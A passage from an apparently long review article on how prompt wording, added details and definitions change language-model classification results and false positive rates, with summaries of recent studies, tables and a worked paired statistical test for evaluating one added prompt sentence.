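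However, Hua and colleagues' data show that individual answers do change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, ranging from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA. The researchers present this as evidence of stability, but for the other 27%, at least one reworded prompt changed whether the answer was correct. The rate for a single rewording would be lower, because an answer has more chances to change across 12 prompts.

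### Underspecified prompts

Some experiments used prompts that barely described the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* compares ten minimal prompts, which give no instructions, with ten that state the task and list the labels. It tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models on film reviews, news topics and multiple-choice questions.

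Clear instructions often helped. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they raised average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 43.6% to 57.0% and cut the standard deviation between prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. But in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, they lowered average accuracy on film reviews from 82.6% to 77.6% and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9. Adding two worked examples per label was more reliable. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, adding them to minimal prompts raised accuracy on film reviews from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4.

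The study also measured the probability of each label as the next token. With minimal prompts, the base Llama-3.1-8B gave the news label "world" a probability of 0.005%, compared with 11.2% when the prompt listed the labels. Prompts that made the labels more probable also tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.757 for Llama-3.1, 0.532 for Llama-3.2 and 0.337 for Llama-2.

The researchers trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on the vectors in each layer to test whether the models had worked out the answer internally. In Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, the probe's accuracy peaked around layer 20, where it was high even with minimal prompts, then fell to about chance in the last layers. The researchers conclude that an underspecified prompt mostly affects how the model expresses an answer and has little effect on how it processes the item.

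This evidence is weaker than it seems. The probe learned the task from labelled examples, so its success shows that the middle layers contain the necessary information, but not that the model uses it. The probe's fall to chance at the last layer is also odd, because the model calculates its output from that layer, and the base Llama-3.1-8B was right on 69.2% of film reviews even with minimal prompts. The probe may have missed information that was there.

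### Changes beyond ordinary variation between runs

Even with careful scoring and clear instructions, a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measures how often this happens when a server receives the same requests in a different order. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can slightly change how numbers are rounded. Reordering changed whether the answer was correct for about 0.3% to 0.4% of multiple-choice questions and about 6% of competition mathematics problems. No answers changed when the server used a computation method that gives the same result for any batch.

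In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared the effect of new instructions with the variation from repeating the same prompt. GPT-4.1 judged which of two models had responded better to each of 500 requests. Repeating the same judging prompt at temperature zero changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) for 21.2% of the requests, but the overall score moved by only about one point.

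One of Yorke's changes was to add a domain statement, which told the judge that the requests were for help with coding. Adding it changed 23.3% of the outcomes. Rerunning the same prompt changed 21.2% of outcomes without the statement and 17.7% with it. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves about 3.8 points due to the statement. When only reruns of the original prompt were used as the baseline, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

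The statement was also false for 247 of the requests, all mathematics problems, and most of its effect came from those. A true but redundant domain statement therefore had little effect on this judge. The task was to choose between two responses, so the experiment did not measure false positives.

Other changes in wording have clearly changed answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a judge sorted research questions into categories. Agreement between runs, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.90 to 0.95 for identical prompts and about 0.7 when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

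In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to answer in an exact number of words. A program counted the words, so scoring errors cannot explain the results. On average, the models complied 54.9% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words" and 48.2% of the time when told "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words". Random variation is unlikely to account for this 6.7-point gap, because two separate runs of the shorter wording in a related test with 11 models gave compliance rates of 49.5% and 49.2%.

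The changes that remain after accounting for these objections mostly affect borderline items. When Yorke repeated the original prompt, 43.4% of tied outcomes changed, compared with about 5% of the clearest ones. This fits a decision threshold, since a small shift in the score or the threshold can only change the answer for items already near the threshold. The evidence for large swings in average accuracy is weaker. In the studies that control for scoring or random variation, averages usually move by a few points or less, although the word-count results show that some wordings have larger effects.

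### The same changes given to people

People also respond to the wording of instructions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested the same changes to the instructions on human annotators and five open models. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion it expressed. Ten people labelled each item under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

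The researchers scored how far each change to the instructions shifted the distribution of answers, with zero meaning no shift. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because each item had only ten human answers, compared with 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. A second group of people working from the original instructions would have shown how much of the 0.32 was noise.

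The variation between changes is more informative. The score had a standard deviation of 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people, so it depended much more on the specific change for models. For example, the order of the labels strongly affected models but had less effect on people.

Statistical tests still found that eight of the 18 changes shifted people's answers. Some of the eight added information, such as definitions of the labels, or altered the options, such as by using a seven-point scale. One, "Be careful with your answer," was close to a redundant detail. It shifted people's answers about emotion but not about offensiveness, and it affected people more than models. Chance alone would produce about one result this strong in 18 tests, so this finding needs repeating.

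These results make it harder to call every changed answer a defect. An annotator who answers differently after reading a definition has learned what the researcher wants, and a model that does the same may be behaving correctly. Questions about offensiveness and emotion also have no single right answer. A changed answer is more clearly a defect when the prompt change carries no information and the item has a right answer, which is one reason Li and colleagues want the comparison repeated on more objective tasks. Webson and colleagues gave people and models an inference task, and both mostly ignored an irrelevant complaint about grammar.

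Some reversals are hard to justify under any interpretation. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT models seemed to have consistent moral preferences, such as saving more lives. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences. A false positive also harms the user just as much whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.

### Models released in the second half of 2026

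No one appears to have tested the newest models by adding an unneeded sentence to a yes-or-no prompt and counting false positives on a large set of items. The refusal study by Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the newest models on too few requests, and other recent results are less direct evidence.

Wording still matters in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the creatures that models invent for another planet. One rewording of the request raised the average score of all four models tested, with Claude Opus 5.5 rising from 4.26 to 6.57. Another raised GPT-6 Astra's average from 3.07 to 5.07 but barely changed Claude's. These averages come from only ten responses per wording, and a small change in a creative request can reasonably lead to a different creature.

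*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about whether to help a living being or save an object first. It found no reliable effect on how often each of four models put the living being first. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in that rate, as they do in average accuracy.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra changed its answers to moral questions only twice in 24,000 attempts when a follow-up message pressured it, for instance by expressing doubt. This was a different kind of test, because the model had already answered and usually had access to its earlier reasoning. The result therefore does not show that its first answer would stay the same if the prompt changed.

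*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer lowered the base model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40% of their original value. After the model was trained on examples with irrelevant text, the loss fell to 10%. The retrieved documents were related to the questions, so they were probably more distracting than random words would have been.

The most direct evidence on false positives comes from *MARQ* (2026), a system in which models use engineering guidance to check a project's written requirements. Here, a false positive is a sound requirement that the model flags as faulty. With the guidance, Claude Opus 5's average false positive rate for ambiguity fell from 59% to 30%, but its rate for incorrect requirements rose from 2% to 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for unnecessary requirements fell from 73% to 26%. These results show that added text can still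 move a recent model's false positive rate by tens of points in either direction, but MARQ changes much more than one sentence, so they do not show what effect a short phrase would have.

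## Details that reduce false positives and ways to test a prompt

Details that tell the model exactly what counts as a positive are the most likely to lower the false positive rate. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions within the privacy policies of ten popular apps. A simple prompt gave only the task and the output format. A detailed prompt added that two statements contradict each other if one denies collecting or sharing a broad category of data and the other admits it for a specific item in that category, or if one admits it for the category and the other denies it for the item.

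| Model and prompt | Pairs flagged | Real contradictions | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, simple | 35 | 6 | 29 | 17.1% |
| Gemini, detailed | 28 | 7 | 21 | 25.0% |
| GPT, simple | 44 | 4 | 40 | 9.1% |
| GPT, detailed | 19 | 5 | 14 | 26.3% |

With the criteria, GPT produced about two-thirds fewer false positives and found one more real contradiction, but about three-quarters of the flagged pairs were still false positives. The counts are small enough that the differences in precision could be due to chance. When the researchers moved part of the detailed prompt into a system prompt, GPT's precision fell from 26.3% to 20.8%.

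Nobody had labelled every contradiction in the ten policies beforehand, so the study can't give a false positive rate or a full measure of recall. But together the four combinations of model and prompt found 18 different real contradictions, and none found more than seven, so each missed at least 11.

### Why a definition can exclude a near miss

A near miss is a negative item that closely resembles a positive one. In WhatsApp's policy, one sentence names WhatsApp Ireland as the service provider for European users, and another lists WhatsApp LLC in the United States as the contact for privacy questions. This pair is clearly negative under the criteria because neither sentence denies collecting or sharing anything. The simple prompt led to a false positive on it, perhaps because the company names differ, but the detailed prompt did not.

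"Use common sense" gives the model no specific condition to check, so the model has to decide whether two company names conflict, or whether a one-digit difference in a headphone's model number matters. Under the instruction "Count two listings as a match only if the brand and model number agree", headphones whose model numbers differ by one digit are not a match.

In signal detection terms, a good definition raises d′ by lowering the scores of near misses without changing those of real positives. A general cue may only move the threshold, as calibration does. If a near miss scores higher than some real positives, a threshold strict enough to remove it also removes those positives. GPT raised fewer flags, which might reflect a stricter threshold, but that alone would not be expected to uncover an extra contradiction. One extra contradiction is too little evidence to decide between a stricter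 threshold and a higher d′.

More detail did not always help. In another task, the models looked for terms that a policy defined differently from California's privacy law or that fell outside the law's categories. With the detailed prompt, which listed those categories, Gemini's false positives rose from 15 to 24 and its correct findings fell from 49 to 39, while GPT's results barely changed. A list of standard terms may lead a model to flag anything missing from the list. In a third task, the models picked out the data, action, recipient and purpose in each sentence, and adding definitions cut GPT's precision from 88.1% to 65.0% on one sample.

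### Which parts of a codebook matter

Researchers who hire people to label text usually give them a codebook, a document with background, category definitions and worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested which parts of a codebook help a language model. They used three codebooks from experimental economics. One is for separating promises from empty talk in a game about contributing to a shared fund. The other two are for grading how many steps ahead a player thinks, in a voting game and in coordination games.

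The researchers divided each codebook into category instructions, a description of the experiment, the underlying theory (for the two grading tasks) and worked examples. The category instructions appeared either in full or as a single line. The description and the theory appeared in full, at two shorter lengths or not at all. They tried every combination of these versions on GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B, and tested the examples with the shortest and fullest prompts. Including their other experiments, they sent about 703,000 requests.

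These are GPT 5.4's rates of agreement with the human labels:

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line on the categories | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One line and worked examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full text without examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full text and worked examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

With the same full prompts, agreement over the three tasks ranged from 82% to 88% for GPT 5.4 and from 68% to 87% for the other models. The paper's headline result incorrectly presents the GPT 5.4 range as agreement "across the four models."

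The full text made little difference for promises, probably because the model could already identify them. The 21 worked examples helped, perhaps by showing what these annotators counted as a promise. In the grading tasks, which depend on a technical theory, the full text raised agreement by more than 30 points. Category instructions mattered most, and the theory and the description of the experiment mainly helped when those instructions were missing. The smaller models did best with full instructions and little or no background.

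Lengthening the codebook by 50% to 275% had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, whether the added text was relevant elaboration or irrelevant text of the same length. Both kinds of text affected the smaller models, but these effects mostly disappeared once the prompt included worked examples.

A domain statement, a sentence naming the type of game, was a partial exception. It raised GPT 5.4's agreement by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination games, even though the full codebook already described the game. Assigning an expert role did not significantly help any model when the codebook was complete.

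The test set included only items on which two human annotators had agreed, which removes many borderline cases. This matters most for promises, where the annotators' agreement was only 0.48 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The main results also combine false positives and false negatives, so they don't show whether the worked examples reduced false positives.

### Shortening the prompt

If surplus text has no benefit, a user might want to remove it automatically. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, tested three ways to do this:

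- **Repeated shortening:** a model condenses the prompt, then condenses the result, and so on.
- **Evolutionary search:** a model writes several shorter versions, and the best ones serve as starting points for the next round.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the researchers train a model to shorten prompts, rewarding it for short prompts that produce similar answers.

They scored each candidate by giving equal weight to its length relative to the original prompt and its BERTScore, which measures how close the new answer is in meaning to the original answer. The test set contained 60 open-ended prompts written by AI models, averaging 128 words.

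The evolutionary search cut prompts to an average of 4% of their original length with Llama-3.1-8B and 19% with Qwen2.5-32B. Average BERTScores were between 0.88 and 0.90 for all three methods. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, but each candidate prompt takes one model call to write and another to answer. The reinforcement learning method also requires training.

The similarity scores don't reflect large losses of content. One original prompt asked for an explanation of photosynthesis for 10th-grade students that covered the Calvin cycle, the role of stomata and the effects of deforestation without heavy jargon. The search reduced it to "Photosynthesis in 5 steps", which drops the audience and all three topics. Its BERTScore was still 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a much fuller version from the reinforcement learning method. Under the scoring formula, the shorter length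 added about seven times as much to the score as the lost similarity took away. In one run, Qwen replaced some English words with Chinese ones, which take fewer characters.

The same formula could delete the sentence in a labelling prompt that excludes a near miss. Similarity to the old answers is also the wrong target if those answers contain false positives. A safer procedure would delete one sentence at a time and count false positives and false negatives on labelled items after each deletion.

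### Training a model to ignore wording

Another approach is to change the model instead of the prompt. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained models on several phrasings of each task. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies the size and direction of the adjustment to each of the model's parameters. Standard training averages these gradients. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

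Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES reduces this conflict in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of each phrasing's adjustments to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining adjustments in each direction and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the adjustments in that direction.

Suppose three phrasings produce adjustments of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5 to one parameter, and all three survive the first step. The ordinary average is +0.1. Prompt-TIES chooses the positive direction because the positive adjustments total 0.8, which is larger than the 0.5 in the negative direction. It then averages the two positive values to get +0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

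Sadrieh trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others. The table compares ordinary training on shuffled phrasings with Prompt-TIES. The average score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the written answers match the reference answers. The variance is how much the score for one item changes between phrasings, averaged over items that the model could solve with at least one phrasing.

| Model | Average score, ordinary and TIES | Variance in written answers, ordinary and TIES | Variance when ranking listed answers, ordinary and TIES |
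|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.522, 0.500 | 0.114, 0.067 | 0.165, 0.151 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.548, 0.541 | 0.124, 0.056 | 0.064, 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658, 0.643 | 0.031, 0.026 | 0.154, 0.149 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.599, 0.550 | 0.033, 0.034 | 0.057, 0.058 |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance of written answers in the two small models but slightly lowered their average score. It had little or no benefit in the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

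The last column suggests that the benefit is narrower than the thesis claims. When Sadrieh instead checked which listed answer each model gave the highest probability, Prompt-TIES barely changed the variance in any model. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changes in how the small models write their answers rather than in which answer they rate as most probable.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six items on which the ordinary model's answers varied most. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer with every phrasing for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

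Training with several phrasings took six to ten hours per run, on one high-end GPU for the small models and four for the larger ones. Prompt-TIES also needs memory to store a separate gradient for each phrasing. Like masking attention heads, it requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work on closed models.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Before changing a prompt, a user can measure how much the answers depend on its wording. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for classification tasks. Both begin by having a model write many rephrasings of the task description (30 in the paper) and labelling every item with each one. Let p(y | x) be the share of rephrasings that give item x the label y. Sensitivity is

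S(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C

where the sum runs over the C possible labels. It is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same label and 1 if the answers divide evenly among all the labels. Consistency compares two items, x and x′, that have the same correct label:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

It is 1 if the two items receive each label equally often and 0 if they never receive the same label. Averaging over all pairs gives the consistency for that class.

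Suppose a tester runs four negative items with 30 rephrasings of a yes-or-no question:

| Negative item | "Yes" answers | Sensitivity | Consistency with item A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Sensitivity identifies C, whose answer depends entirely on the wording. Measuring it doesn't require correct labels, so a user can run it on new data and send the most sensitive items to a person. But A and D have the same sensitivity score, although D is a false positive every time. Consistency separates A from D, but calculating it requires knowing that both are negative. A model that answered yes to everything would have perfect scores on both measures and a false positive rate of 100%.

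When sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording affects the items of a class in a similar way, so one improvement to the prompt may fix many of them. Low consistency means that the model treats items of the same class differently, possibly because the class contains subtypes that the prompt doesn't mention.

Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to improve a prompt that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The ten most sensitive questions for Llama-3-70B all asked about dates, such as when the Hindenburg crashed, and belonged in the class "Number". The class name doesn't make clear that it includes dates. Adding one sentence to the prompt saying that it does raised the share of correct answers on these ten questions from 51% to 86% across the rephrasings.

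A repair like this can create false positives elsewhere. The researchers also added a sentence saying that questions starting with "What is" generally belong to "Description". The added sentence fixed most of the inconsistent items they had selected, but it could lead a model to label "What is the capital of Peru?" as a description instead of a location. They report results only for the selected items, so the number of new errors is unknown.

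The rephrasings also need checking, because they can change the task. One of the paper's tasks has two labels, "entailment" and a combined label for contradictions and neutral statements, but several rephrasings list entailment, contradiction and neutrality as separate options. Some of the measured sensitivity may come from that change.

### A paired test for one added detail

Someone who wants to know whether a particular phrase adds false positives can test it directly:

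1. Collect several hundred negative items and several hundred positive ones, labelled by people using the same rule that the prompt should apply. Include near misses, and leave out any items used to write the prompt.
2. Choose a base prompt and add one detail to it. Keep the rest of the prompt, the model version, the settings and the method of reading answers the same.
3. Make a control prompt by putting a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. For "Use common sense", the control might be "Rivers flow downhill".
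4. Run each prompt an odd number of times, such as five, and use the majority answer for each item. Alternate between the prompts so that any change in the provider's service affects them all.
5. Count the changed answers separately for negative and positive items.

Suppose the detail is a commonsense cue and the test includes 500 negative items:

| | "No" with the cue | "Yes" with the cue |
|---|---|---|
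| "No" with the base prompt | 410 | 30 |
| "Yes" with the base prompt | 12 | 48 |

The cue turned 30 correct "no" answers into false positives and corrected 12 existing ones. This raised the number of false positives from 60 to 78 and the false positive rate from 12.0% to 15.6%.

McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski used for their comparisons, shows whether chance could easily explain the difference. It ignores the 458 items whose answers stayed the same. If the cue had no effect, a changed answer would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

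χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

The corresponding p-value is about 0.006. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 in 42 coin tosses is 0.008. The false positive rate rose by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.1 points.

Pairing the answers makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard items. A test that treated the 60 and 78 false positives as coming from two separate groups of 500 items would give a p-value of about 0.10. With only 100 negative items, even a paired test would give an exact p-value of 0.29, because the same effect would produce about six changes in one direction and two in the other.

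Random variation between runs doesn't favour "yes" or "no" on average, but it can hide a real effect. If another 20 answers had changed at random in each direction, the split would be 50 to 32 and the p-value would rise to about 0.05. Taking the majority answer over several runs reduces this noise. The runs shouldn't be counted as extra items in the test, since five runs of 500 items still cover only 500 items. Comparing repeated runs of the base prompt also shows how many changes to expect from noise alone, which is the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' correction for accuracy.

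The control prompt shows whether the cue's meaning matters or whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. The tester should compare the cue with the neutral sentence directly, using the same paired test. If the neutral sentence also produced about 78 false positives, the wording of the cue would probably not be the cause. Several neutral sentences are better than one, because a single sentence may have its own associations.

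A tester who tries many details needs a stricter p-value threshold. If ten details have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. Dividing 0.05 by ten gives a threshold of 0.005, and the cue's exact p-value of 0.008 would be slightly above it. The tester could then repeat the test for that cue alone on new items.

### When the model changes

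A result for one model may not hold for its replacement. In experiments by Errica and colleagues, a simple prompt for classifying the relationship between two statements had an average sensitivity of 0.018 with Llama-3-70B and 0.203 with Mixtral. Sadrieh found that two small models had the same best single phrasing for training on only about 30% of datasets. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected by random text.

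Successive models from one company may be more alike. Çelebi and Penczynski compared the labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT 5.4. Agreement between neighbouring versions was 0.89 to 0.91 for promises and 0.84 to 0.88 for the voting game, compared with 0.48 for the annotators on the same scale. But this was agreement on one complete prompt, and two versions could still react differently to an added sentence.

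A user should therefore keep the labelled items and repeat the whole test, including the base and control prompts, whenever the model changes. If the user reran only the prompt with the cue, they couldn't tell whether a difference in the results came from the cue or from the new model.

### Weighing false positives against lost recall

A detail that lowers the false positive rate may also make the model miss more real positives. When Aryal and colleagues had Gemini check privacy policies against European disclosure rules, the detailed prompt raised precision from 74% to 88% but lowered recall from 100% to 92%. The same paired test on positive items would show whether such a drop in recall is larger than chance would explain.

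Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common positives are and what each mistake costs. Suppose a new definition lowers the false positive rate from 12% to 6% and recall from 90% to 80%. In 1,000 items, the errors would be:

| Positives in 1,000 items | False positives, before and after | Missed positives, before and after | Total errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108, 54 | 10, 20 | 118, 74 |
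| 500 | 60, 30 | 50, 100 | 110, 130 |

When positives are rare, the definition removes 54 false positives and adds ten misses, so it is worth using unless a miss is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a false positive. When half the items are positive, it removes 30 false positives and adds 50 misses, so it is worth using only if a miss is less than 0.6 times as harmful. The user has to weigh the measured counts this way because telling the model which mistake is worse had inconsistent effects in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

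In this example, d′ is about 2.5 before the change and 2.4 after it, so the definition mostly made the model less likely to answer yes.
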